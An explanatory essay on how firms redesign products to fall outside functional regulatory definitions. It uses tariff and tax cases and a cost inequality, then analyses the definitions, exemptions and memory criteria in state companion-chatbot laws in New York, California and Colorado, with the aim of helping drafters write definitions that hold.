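# How functional definitions of regulated AI systems are designed around, and how to draft them so that they hold

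## What a regulatory perimeter is and when a firm redesigns its product to leave it

A regulatory perimeter is the line between what a rule covers and what it does not. Tax codes, drug laws and vehicle standards all have one, as does banking law, where it separates banks from firms that merely resemble them. Some laws on artificial intelligence draw the line at a threshold of computing power. Others use a functional definition, which covers a system based on what it does or can do, regardless of its name, maker or technology. For example, state statutes on companion chatbots apply to conversational systems that offer a continuing, human-like relationship, though the exact test differs by state.

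Functional definitions suit a field where products change quickly, because legislators do not have to name future products in advance. Their weakness is that firms decide what their products do. A firm can make a lawful change, called a design-around, that takes its product outside the definition while the harm the rule was meant to prevent continues.

### The parts of a definition

An invented rule will serve to name the parts. Suppose a legislature worries that lending apps push people into loans they cannot repay, and passes this:

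> A loan assistant is an AI system that (a) answers consumers in free text, (b) runs on a mobile phone, (c) recommends a particular loan, and (d) submits the application without asking the consumer to confirm it. The operator of a loan assistant must check that each borrower can afford the loan.

The operator is the person or firm that makes the system available to users and carries the duties. Each lettered condition is an element, which a product can meet or fail independently of the others. The word "and" makes the test conjunctive, so the definition covers only products that meet every element, and a firm can take its product outside the definition by removing any one of them. With "or" instead, the test would be disjunctive, and the definition would cover any product that met at least one element.

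Joining the elements with "or" makes the definition much harder to escape but far too broad. It would cover a translation app because the app runs on a phone, and the operator would then have to check whether travellers can afford loans. Drafters use "and" instead because each added element excludes some product that nobody meant to cover, but each also gives firms another way to escape the definition.

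### What pulls business across the line

Goodhart's classic account, *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), argues that regulation "that actually bites" tends to penalise firms inside the regulated sector relative to those just outside it, so business flows outward. He called this the boundary problem. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022) explains that effective rules lower the return on capital inside the perimeter, and capital moves to where the return is higher. The growth of shadow banking before 2008 is the best-known case. Moving an activity to a form or firm outside the perimeter because the rules there are lighter is called perimeter arbitrage.

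The argument applies only to effective rules, because a rule that places no burden on firms gives them no reason to leave the perimeter. Some firms may therefore leave even when a rule is well drafted. Goodhart also concedes that critics of any boundary will be partly right.

A regulatory perimeter can widen over decades even though firms have an incentive to leave it. Arseneau and colleagues, all at the US Federal Reserve, found that institutions without prudential supervision held about 35% of American financial-sector assets from 1980 until the late 1990s, and that this share has fallen since. They make no claim about the cause, and their data exclude hedge funds and private equity, so the finding can't establish how much business left the perimeter.

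A firm can also leave the perimeter by moving across a national border. *Border problems* (Goodhart and Lastra, 2010) describes national borders as a second porous boundary, alongside the one between regulated and unregulated activity. Better wording of a definition does little to stop such moves.

The incentive is easy to see in taxes on physical goods. *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation* (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, 2017) models a tax that jumps when some characteristic of a product, such as a vehicle's weight, passes a fixed level. In the model, buyers who already wanted a product below that level carry on as before. Those who wanted one somewhat above it now choose a product exactly at that level. The rest value the characteristic enough to pay the higher tax.

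Most of the real cases they collect are of the second sort. American manufacturers responded to an excise tax on arrow shafts of 18 inches or more by making shafts of 17.9 inches. Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, so makers there built a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

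Gillitzer and colleagues find that a tax authority with only a few rates will generally do best with a schedule in which the tax jumps at a line. For a drafter, then, the useful question is where to put the line, and the answer depends on how firms will respond to it.

### The firm's choice

A firm whose product meets a functional definition can comply or it can drop an element. Let L be the value it loses by the redesign, in customers, revenue and engineering time. Let q be the chance that a court finds the redesigned product covered all the same, P the firm's whole bill in that event, and C the cost of compliance, all over the same period. The firm redesigns when

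L + qP < C

The term qP is the expected penalty. (If both sides are larger than the profit on the product, the firm will withdraw it, a case the inequality leaves out.)

Suppose a lender's app meets all four elements of the invented rule, and the required affordability checks would cost $2 million a year (these figures are also invented). The firm could instead replace free text with menus of ready-made questions, which would drive away customers worth $0.4 million. Its lawyers estimate a 10% chance that the firm would then lose in court and owe $5 million, an expected penalty of $0.5 million. The redesign's expected cost is $0.9 million, less than half the cost of compliance, so the firm goes ahead. Its app still recommends the same loans to nearly the same people, and nobody checks whether they can repay.

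Suppose the legislature had defined a loan assistant by element (c) alone, as an AI system that recommends a particular loan. The app could then leave the perimeter only by replacing its recommendations with a plain list, which would lose the firm $5 million. Adding the same expected penalty brings the cost of the redesign to $5.5 million, compared with $2 million for compliance. The firm therefore keeps the recommendations and starts checking its borrowers.

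The first result is sensitive to q. If the lawyers put the chance of defeat above 32%, the menus are expected to cost more than compliance, because 32% of $5 million plus the lost $0.4 million equals the $2 million cost of compliance. A drafter can therefore influence the firm's decision through the choice of elements, which sets L, and through the wording and sanctions, which set qP.

A dispute over vans showed how hard q is to estimate. Ford imported its Transit Connect from Turkey into the United States, where the duty was 25% on cargo vehicles and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". The vans arrived with a second row of seats, including seat belts. Before the vans left the port, workers unbolted those seats, fixed a steel panel into the footwell to make a flat floor, and sent the vehicles to customers as two-seat cargo vans. Ford knew that no one would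 sit in the rear seats, so it had already removed their headrests and some of their internal wires and covered them in cheaper fabric.

The US Court of International Trade accepted all this in 2017 as legitimate tariff engineering. The Federal Circuit reversed on the same undisputed facts in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), holding that "principally designed for" requires considering intended use. The van's basic structure, which it shared with a passenger model, favoured Ford, but the sham seats and the reasons for them outweighed it.

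The outcome also gives a rough idea of P. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle allegations, with no finding of liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M*. Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024) splits the sum into about $183.5 million of lost duties and a little over $181 million of penalties. If C is the lost duties and P is the whole sum, the break-even chance of defeat is about one half. On money alone, a firm that thought it would probably win would have fitted the seats. This calculation is only approximate, because it ignores legal fees and the cost of the seats, and because the settlement also covered claims that Ford had understated the value of some vehicles.

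Small differences in wording change q a lot. The Federal Circuit had to distinguish an older case about a tariff line for bicycles "not designed for use with" wide tyres. The importer in that case had shipped its bicycles with narrow tyres and cited the manufacturer's intent. The court refused to give intent that weight and looked at the physical design, so the importer lost. A test of capability therefore caught the bicycles, and a test of purpose caught the vans, which might well have escaped a test of basic structure alone.

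### Two questions to ask of any criterion

Some redesigns do what the legislator wanted. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) gives the example of federal and Californian laws that effectively banned the incandescent light bulb and so forced the development of compact fluorescent, LED and halogen alternatives. The makers left the banned category by replacing a wasteful bulb with more efficient ones.

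Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, separates good redesigns from bad ones by asking whether they contain real innovation, an idea he borrows from patent law. Competitors may "invent around" a patent by building something outside its claims, but under the doctrine of equivalents a product that merely swaps in a known substitute for a claimed part still infringes. The test suits patent law, which aims to encourage invention, but it is a poor guide for a safety rule, because an ingenious redesign can leave all of the harm in place and a trivial one, such as adding a confirmation screen to a lending app, can remove much of it.

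For safety rules, the inequality suggests asking two different questions about each element, namely how much the firm would lose by dropping it and whether dropping it would reduce the harm. The four elements of the loan rule cover all four combinations of answers, and the losses are again invented.

| | Dropping it leaves the harm | Dropping it reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to drop** | (a) Free text, $0.4 million. Firms leave and the harm goes on: a design-around. | (d) No confirmation step, $0.6 million. Firms leave and fewer people end up with loans they did not mean to take. |
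| **Costly to drop** | (b) Runs on a phone, $7 million. Firms stay and comply, for a reason unrelated to the harm. | (c) Recommends a loan, $5 million. Firms stay and comply, and any that leave stop steering borrowers. |

Element (c) is a good basis for a definition. Element (b) is as reliable only while customers insist on phones. If they take to some other device, firms can leave the perimeter at little cost, and the public gains nothing when they do.

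Element (a) does more damage than its own cell suggests, because under a conjunctive test the firm can leave the perimeter by dropping whichever element is cheapest to drop. Dropping (a) and dropping (d) both cost less than compliance, but dropping (a) is $0.2 million cheaper, so the firm does that and borrowers never see a confirmation screen. The drafter presumably included (a) to keep the rule narrow, but deleting it would make dropping (d) the cheapest exit, which would help borrowers. Under a disjunctive test, the firm would have to drop all four features to leave, which would cost $13 million if the losses are additive, so it would comply.

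Neither question has a single answer for a whole industry. Firms differ, as buyers do in the model of Gillitzer and colleagues. One firm may be able to drop a feature with little loss while another depends on it to attract customers, so the same element of a definition can keep some firms inside the perimeter while others redesign to leave it. Numerical thresholds are especially suspect on the first question, because a product just under the number is usually almost as good as one just over it. An archer, for example, loses very little by giving up a tenth of an inch. Answering the second question often takes an experiment. If borrowers turn out to tap through the confirmation screen without reading it, (d) belongs in the left-hand column with (a).

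### Avoision

Legal scholars use "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Leo Katz, a law professor, used the word in his 1996 book *Ill-Gotten Gains* for acts that fall between legitimate avoidance and illegitimate evasion, according to Kirkus Reviews. Avoision takes its meaning from the more common usage, which comes from tax, where "avoidance" is lawful and "evasion" is not. However, Nussim (2019), in an encyclopedia of law and economics, says that "avoidance" has no clear definition in the academic literature and applies it to illegitimate reactions.

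Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, applied the idea to the European Union's AI Act. They count a manoeuvre as avoision if it meets three conditions:

1. It complies with the letter of the law.
2. It runs against the law's intent in one way or another.
3. It makes economic sense for the firm, for instance because it saves compliance costs.

The third condition restates the inequality in words. The first is harder to apply than it looks, because a firm may learn only much later whether it met it. Ford began importing its vans in 2009 and lost its case in 2019. The second covers more than harm. The AI Act is also meant to promote innovation and a level playing field, so a firm could frustrate its intent without endangering anyone. Someone drafting a safety rule can usually work with the narrower test of harm.

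Yew and colleagues expect the Act to produce such conduct because both compliance and open breach can be expensive. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. A firm therefore has reason to follow the text of the Act while looking for a way around it. When they wrote, they had little documentation of firms doing this under the Act, and no court had interpreted it, so their AI examples are hypotheses. They support these hypotheses with older cases from other fields and sort them into three tiers by how much of the law still applies to the firm afterwards.

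A firm in the scope tier escapes the law entirely. Burk describes how seed producers responded to the EU's strict rules on crops altered by recombinant DNA techniques. They turned to exposing seeds to radiation or mutagenic chemicals and selecting the useful mutants, which largely escape those rules. According to Burk, there is no sign that these crops are safer, and growers have had to withdraw some of them because of raised levels of natural toxins such as cyanide. For AI, Yew and colleagues imagine a firm placing a human reviewer between the system and the decision so that it can argue that the system has no autonomy. People tend to over-rely on AI advice, so the reviewer may change few decisions even if the firm's legal position changes.

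The exemptions tier covers firms that fall under the law and claim one of its exemptions. Japan used the scientific research exemption in the International Whaling Commission's rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Such claims can fail, as they did for several defendants in American patent cases who invoked an exception for experimental use while pursuing revenue. The AI Act exempts systems that firms develop and use solely for scientific research but does not clearly exclude commercial research. Yew and colleagues foresee firms labelling product work as research.

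In the categories tier, the firm stays regulated but moves to a class with lighter duties, so C in the inequality is only the difference between the two classes' burdens. An AI developer might do this by distilling a large model into a smaller one under the Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which a general-purpose model carries extra duties. An older example is Chrysler's PT Cruiser, which qualified as a light truck and so faced more lenient American rules than a passenger car.

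Accounts differ on which feature did it. Yew and colleagues name the distance between the wheels, and Written Description (2016), a blog that summarised Burk's work, likewise names the car's "footprint". Work Truck's *Bush Administration Could Redefine 'Car' and 'Light Truck'* (2003) reports the view of environmental groups that it was the seats, which fold flat to create a truck bed. An official letter lends weight to the seats: the American vehicle regulator, NHTSA, advised that a vehicle would appear to qualify as a light truck if its rear seats came out easily and left a flat floor. (Yew and colleagues also credit Chrysler with stripping out seats after import, a manoeuvre that the court record documents for Ford.)

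The light-truck definition has continued to shape vehicles since then. The Autopian's *How NHTSA Killing The Light Truck Loophole Could Have Strange Outcomes* reports that the regulator is looking to close the loophole, and criticizes vehicles whose approach and departure angles (the slopes they can drive onto and off without scraping) make no sense for how people use them.

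## Breaking a companion chatbot law into its elements

The first step in testing whether a functional definition will hold is to list the elements in the statutory text, the words that join them, the exemptions, and who bears the duty. State companion chatbot laws suit this exercise because legislatures have used quite different wording for roughly the same product.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. Those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. In June, *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) had listed all of these states except Hawaii.

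The count leaves out some related statutes. At least eight other state laws deal only with mental health bots. New York passed another law, article 48, in 2026, and California has enacted more duties for companion chatbots available to children, including risk assessments and age checks, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. States are still proposing new definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states for the year.

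Members of Congress have also introduced bills. The CHAT Act would require a parent's consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, and the AWARE Act would have the Federal Trade Commission produce educational material (Ruckle, *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review*, 2025). The GUARD Act, introduced in autumn 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. By early 2026 the think tank was tracking three federal proposals (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026).

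### New York: three traits joined by "and"

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law regulates the "AI companion". The definition, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025), covers a system that uses AI and is "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" with a user by:

1. retaining information on earlier sessions and on the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further engagement;
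2. asking unprompted, emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to the user; and
3. sustaining an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The "and" means that a chatbot with only two of the three listed traits is not an AI companion. The opening words add another element, that the firm must have designed the system to simulate a relationship. Read strictly, the memory item contains four conditions, because the system must retain information on both sessions and preferences, and must do so both to personalise and to encourage engagement. A court may read the item less strictly, but a firm's lawyers have good reason to argue for the strict reading.

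The item about emotional questions looks weakest. A developer could instruct its chatbot never to ask about feelings unless the user has raised them, while keeping the persona, the memory and the personal conversation. The developer would lose some engagement, since unsolicited questions help to keep people talking, but the change would do little about the harm that article 47 addresses. The article, reproduced in full in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires an operator to make reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. A person who writes about suicide needs that referral whether or not the chatbot asked a question first.

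New York's duties are light, however. Besides the crisis protocol, an operator must notify users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours in a long one. Many firms will find complying cheaper than changing the product. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, or about $5.5 million if it continues for a year, regardless of how many users the operator has.

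### California: a capability and two traits of uncertain status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The law covers an AI system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The words "including by" then introduce two traits, human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship across interactions.

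A plaintiff under California's SB 243 has to show only what the chatbot can do, not why the firm built it. The test is therefore based on capability, like the tariff line for the bicycles, while New York's is based on purpose, like the line for Ford's vans. If a firm designs a general-purpose assistant for office work but lonely people use it for company, the firm has a much better argument in New York than in California that the law doesn't cover its product.

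It is harder to tell whether the two traits after "including by" are requirements or examples. If they are requirements, the definition has five elements and excludes a chatbot that cannot sustain a relationship across interactions. If they are examples, it has three and covers a chatbot that meets social needs in some other way. Published readings differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists both traits as parts of the definition, alongside the capacity to meet social needs. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) warns that plaintiffs may argue that either trait is enough by itself.

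The statute contains evidence for both views. It exempts certain voice devices on condition that they do not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. That condition would be nearly redundant if the definition already required the ability to sustain one, which suggests that the traits are examples. It would not be wholly redundant, because the definition depends on what a system can do and the exemption on what the device does. For the other view, the section on crisis protocols uses the phrase "including, but not limited to, by", so the drafters evidently knew how to mark a list as open but did not do so in the definition.

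This uncertainty raises q, the chance that a court finds a redesigned product still covered. A firm that loses could also owe more than in New York. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. About 5,500 violations at $1,000 each would equal a year of penalties at New York's maximum rate.

### The California bill that used New York's test

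In the same month, the same legislature passed a second definition in AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act. It covered a generative AI system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship "by doing all of the following", and listed New York's three traits almost word for word. The text in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025) differs from New York's in two small but important ways. It has "simulates" where New York has "designed to simulate", so a firm could not avoid the definition by claiming it had not intended to simulate a relationship. It also exempts systems "solely designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, where New York's exemption has "primarily".

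The duties were far heavier. An operator could not offer a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of, among other things, encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual exchanges, or prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs over accuracy or the child's safety. The attorney general could seek $25,000 for each violation, and families could sue for punitive damages.

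The bill combined expensive compliance with a test whose elements must all be met, which is risky under the inequality in the previous section. An operator could have avoided all of those duties by removing the emotional questions from its service for children. That might have helped some children, since the bill's findings list unsolicited outreach among the features that foster excessive use, but the chatbot would have remained just as capable of encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that its broad restrictions could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for minors, so nobody learned how firms would have responded.

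### The broader wording

Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska left the relationship out of the test. Tobey and colleagues report that these states' laws cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, audio or video. Colorado's version has a few more elements, which appear in the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The table uses the details of Colorado's version.

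| | New York, article 47 | California, SB 243 | Colorado, HB 26-1263 (similar core wording in Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Core test** | Designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Capable of meeting a user's social needs | Primarily simulates human conversation and interaction |
| **Other elements** | Memory; unprompted emotional questions; ongoing personal dialogue | Natural language interface; adaptive, human-like responses; perhaps human-like features and a lasting relationship | Accessible to the general public; adaptive communication by text, image or sound |
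| **How they are joined** | "By" doing three things joined by "and" | "And", then "including by" | "And" |
| **Exemptions** | Customer service; efficiency, research and technical assistance; internal use | Business uses; video games; stand-alone voice devices | Eleven in the House version of April 2026; a Senate committee added a twelfth |
| **Who carries the duty** | Whoever operates or provides the companion, including affiliates and owners | Whoever makes the platform available to a user in the state | Whoever develops the service and makes it public, or offers it to a consumer |
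| **Enforcement** | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general; $5,000 for each offending output in the House version |

A firm cannot avoid Colorado's definition by removing memory or emotional questions from its system, because the definition requires neither. If conversation is a minor part of what the system does, the firm could argue that it does not meet the "primarily" requirement. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on an exemption.

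### What a firm would change to qualify for an exemption

An exemption works as one more element with "not" in front of it. If E stands for an element and X for an exemption, a product is covered when

E₁ and E₂ and E₃ … and not X₁ and not X₂ …

Qualifying for one exemption is therefore enough to take a product outside the law, just as dropping one element is. A drafter should ask the same two questions about each exemption: how much the firm loses by qualifying for it, and what happens to the harm when the firm does.

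All three states exempt customer service, but on different terms. In New York, a business must use the system "solely" for customer service or strictly to provide information about its own products. In California, the bot must be "used only" for exempt purposes. To be safe, a shop would have to make its bot refuse other subjects, because if a customer starts telling it about a divorce, the bot may no longer be used "solely" for customer service. A companion app that refused those subjects would no longer offer companionship. Colorado's exemption, in the version the House amended in April, covers programs "primarily designed" for commerce, including shopping and product recommendations. A firm could keep a persona that remembers and consoles its customers, build a shop around it, and argue that the program is primarily designed to sell.

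The productivity exemption is the most useful to general-purpose assistants. New York exempts a system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance. A firm might qualify by changing its advertisements and design documents, without changing the chatbot. Such documents would help less under California's "used only" wording, because that test depends on how the system is used. AB 1064's "solely" would also have been stricter than New York's wording, because one well-documented secondary purpose would have defeated a claim to the exemption.

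This exemption also covers a setting in which parents say serious harm has occurred. Ruckle quotes a parent's Senate testimony from September 2025 that "what began as a homework helper became a confidant". The parent said the chatbot then encouraged his son's suicide. These are allegations in a lawsuit against OpenAI. If they are right, a product's main purpose is a poor guide to what it does for a particular user.

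Video game exemptions show how much an exemption's conditions matter. California exempts a bot inside a game only if its replies are limited to the game and it "cannot discuss" mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A companion firm could put its product inside a game, but it would have to remove the conversations that worry the legislature. "Cannot" is also a hard standard for a language model to meet, because its filters stop most forbidden replies but miss some. Colorado's House version required only that replies stay on the game's subject. In a dating game the subject is the relationship, so a firm could add a score to its companion and sell much the same product.

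California's exemption for voice devices covers a stand-alone speaker that acts as a voice-activated assistant, does not sustain a relationship, and does not generate output likely to elicit an emotional response. A kitchen speaker that sets timers qualifies without any change. BubblePal, a small device that clips onto a child's stuffed animal and makes it talk, would have great trouble qualifying, because its maker would have to remove the emotional attachment that sells the toy. Ruckle reports that BubblePal offers 39 characters and has sold 200,000 units.

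Colorado began with a much looser exemption. As introduced in February 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* exempted a voice interface or assistant for a consumer device, with no limit on what it could say to anyone. The House extended the exemption to text assistants, but only those that could not produce sexual content or "maintain dialogue" about suicide or self-harm. A Senate committee later replaced "maintain" with "encourage". After that change, an assistant that discusses suicide when a user brings it up could qualify for the exemption, provided it does not encourage the conversation.

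The most valuable exemption for large firms covers chatbots built into a bigger service. Colorado's introduced bill exempted any feature within another application, provided that application was not itself a conversational AI service. A company with a popular messaging or search product could qualify by moving its chatbot from a separate app into that product. Users would still talk to the same chatbot. If the move brought it more users, as it might, L, the value lost by the redesign, would be negative, and the firm would have a reason to make the change even without the law.

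The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026) after its April amendments shows that the House deleted this exemption. On 5 May the bill's Senate sponsors proposed a narrower version, which the committee accepted without objection. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* excludes from the exemption features of social media platforms and anything designed to simulate emotional companionship. To qualify, a firm with a chatbot in a photo editor would now have to drop the companion persona as well as the separate app, which is better for the public than the original exemption.

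The new clause has a drafting fault, though. It exempts a feature within another application "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service". If "that" refers to the feature, the exemption is circular, because it exempts only features that the definition never covered. If "that" refers to the surrounding application, the ban on companionship designs also applies to that application rather than to the feature. A companion persona inside a photo editor could then still be exempt, because the photo editor itself wasn't designed for companionship. The Senate made further changes on the floor before it passed the bill on 11 May, and the governor signed the act on 29 May.

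### Who carries the duty

A firm can also fall outside the law by arranging for another company to be the operator. Colorado's introduced bill put the duties on a person that "develops and makes publicly available" a service, which is another conjunctive test. If one company built the chatbot and a second branded it and offered it to the public, neither would meet both conditions. The bill also stated that it created no liability for the developer of an underlying AI system that an operator built into its service.

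The House removed that shield and replaced "develops and" with "makes publicly available or controls access to". The Senate committee then defined an operator as anyone who either develops a service and makes it publicly available or offers one to a consumer. The second alternative now covers the brand in the example. The first covers the builder only if supplying the service to the brand counts as making it publicly available. A draft rule in *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026), from the Colorado Attorney General's Office, would settle this by including an offer "to a third party through sale, licensing, or other means".

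A regulator that closes a statutory gap by rule invites a challenge to its authority. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that several provisions of the October draft "go beyond the statutory text". That draft implements both the chatbot act and a second AI law.

New York's definition of an operator is wider as written, covering a firm's members, affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners if they operate or provide the companion. Moving the chatbot into a subsidiary would therefore do little to avoid the law. New York limits the law's scope through its definition of a user, which covers only people who use the companion for personal use within the state.

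### Who asked for the exemptions

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*, published in March 2026, compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law that Oregon had just passed. All but Georgia's added an exemption for chatbots inside another service, which could have freed Meta and Google from the bills' duties. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, described a familiar tactic in which lobbyists supply full bill text and use proxy groups to suggest local support.

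Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about Google's role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill. He described Google as "consistent on what they want to see" when it works with lawmakers on individual provisions. The bills' shared wording is good evidence of a common source, but it does not show who wrote it.

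Colorado's legislature narrowed the exemption, and Hawaii's enacted law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business uses or narrow functions, according to Tobey and colleagues. Arizona is not among the twelve states.

The record in California is fuller. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that several industry groups at first opposed both California bills, then came round to SB 243 after winning concessions. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support days before the final vote, citing "industry-friendly exemptions" for video games and smart speakers and the loss of third-party audits. Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians also withdrew their support. Two people briefed on the talks said the governor's office had been consulted on the late amendments. The account does not name the company that asked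 for either exemption.

The Chamber of Progress and TechNet, another trade group, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense. Those sums cover every bill the groups worked on and exclude the third quarter, when most of the bargaining over these two bills probably took place.

### The complaint that the definitions catch too much

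Business groups and their lawyers worry instead that the definition covers too much. Before the governor signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring listed ordinary products that might count as companions: shopping assistants that remember preferences, website bots that greet returning customers, banking bots that help users manage stress, and "study buddy" bots that encourage students. Many of these products mainly serve an exempt purpose, but they may still lose the exemption if they also chat in a friendly way, because it applies only to bots "used only" for that purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise doubts whether firms can tell if a series of customer service conversations amounts to a "sustained" relationship.

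A law firm that sells compliance advice benefits from reading the law broadly, but the text supports this reading. The firm suggests that clients consider limiting what the chatbot does, or clearly documenting that its primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Limiting a banking bot to banking probably does no harm and may do some good, but documenting its primary purpose changes nothing for the user.

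Some complaints about the breadth of a definition are objections to the duties attached to it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the Chamber of Progress, wrote of AB 1064 that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition". In the same article he called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". Yet SB 243 had the wider definition in the bills' final form, because AB 1064 required all three of New York's traits and SB 243 did not. Both bills were still changing when he wrote, which may explain part of the contrast, but the difference in duties is the likelier explanation. AB 1064 would have kept many products away from children, while SB 243 mostly required notices, crisis protocols and reports.

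The harm done by an overly broad definition depends on the duties the law imposes on the products it covers. A bank whose assistant falls under SB 243 by accident must publish a crisis protocol, warn that the chatbot may not suit some minors, and, from July 2027, send the state an annual report. Those duties are inconvenient but manageable, whereas AB 1064 would have required the bank either to show that its assistant could not foreseeably put a teenager's beliefs ahead of the facts or to keep teenagers from using it.

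## Testing a criterion based on memory between sessions

Memory is one of the three traits in New York's 2025 definition of an AI companion, and it may be a requirement in California's. The line between a chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation and one that does not is much less clear than it appears, because of how the software works.

### How a chatbot remembers

A language model keeps nothing between one reply and the next. Its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same however much a user tells it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the application around the model typically supplies the relevant history, or a summary of it, with each new message. This happens even within a single conversation. If a user writes "My name is Ana" and then asks "What's my name?", the application sends the model both messages. If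 it sent only the question, the model could not answer.

Long-term memory adds a storage step. The application might save a profile with fields such as diet and home city, a summary of each conversation, or whole transcripts that it can search by meaning. When the user comes back, the application selects what seems relevant and adds that text to the model's input. Loomba and Leong give the example of someone who asks for dinner recommendations and gets suitable ones because the application had saved a note about a gluten allergy.

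"Retain" therefore describes what the application stores and for how long, rather than a property of the model, and a firm can change it without retraining the model. The firm also decides where one session ends and the next begins. A message from two minutes ago and a note from two months ago both reach the model as text in its input.

### Three wordings

The memory criterion in New York's article 47 is "retaining information on prior interactions" to personalise interactions and encourage engagement. California's SB 243 instead refers to the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and does not mention information.

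New York's later law, article 48, bars operators from offering certain features, including memory, to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. LaCasse reported the signing on 28 October 2026 in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The memory clause, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), restricts the use of information about a user's health, well-being or personal matters that the operator acquired "from the user" more than twelve hours earlier or "in any previous user session".

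Of the two New York laws, only article 47 makes memory part of its definition, so a firm that removes memory from its system is no longer covered by that law, including its crisis protocol requirement. Article 48 covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not it has a memory. A firm that removes memory meets one of article 48's requirements but must still meet the others.

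### Keeping the effect of memory

Removing memory outright would be expensive for a companion firm. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, lists using something a child confided yesterday among the features that many product teams have treated as selling points. A firm will therefore first look for a way to keep the effect of memory while falling outside the criterion's wording. The table gives the likely result of several such changes, based on that wording alone.

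| Change to the product | New York 2025: retaining information | California: sustaining a relationship | New York 2026: using old personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation that never ends | Probably caught | Probably caught | Caught after twelve hours |
| Notes stored on the user's device | Probably caught | Caught | Caught |
| Notes that the user pastes back | Probably escapes | Arguable | Probably escapes |
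| Memory supplied by another company | Arguable | Probably caught | Escapes if the information did not come from the user |
| Notes kept for a stated purpose other than engagement | Arguable | Caught | Caught |
| A constant persona with no recall | Escapes | Arguable | Escapes |

Suppose a companion app has no "new chat" button, and the user opens the same thread every evening for a year. The firm could argue that the whole thread is one interaction, so there are no prior ones. That strains the ordinary meaning of "interaction", and more so as the thread grows. According to Loomba and Leong, models can overlook information in the middle of a long input, and their performance can fall as the input lengthens. Sooner or later, the firm would therefore replace the oldest messages with a summary, and a summary of what someone said last month is plainly retained information. The 2026 clause avoids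 the argument because its twelve-hour limit applies however long the session lasts.

The firm gains little by moving the notes to the user's phone. Nothing would remain on its servers, but article 47 is about what the system does, and the app on the phone is part of the system. Under the 2026 clause, the location of the notes is irrelevant because the chatbot still uses them.
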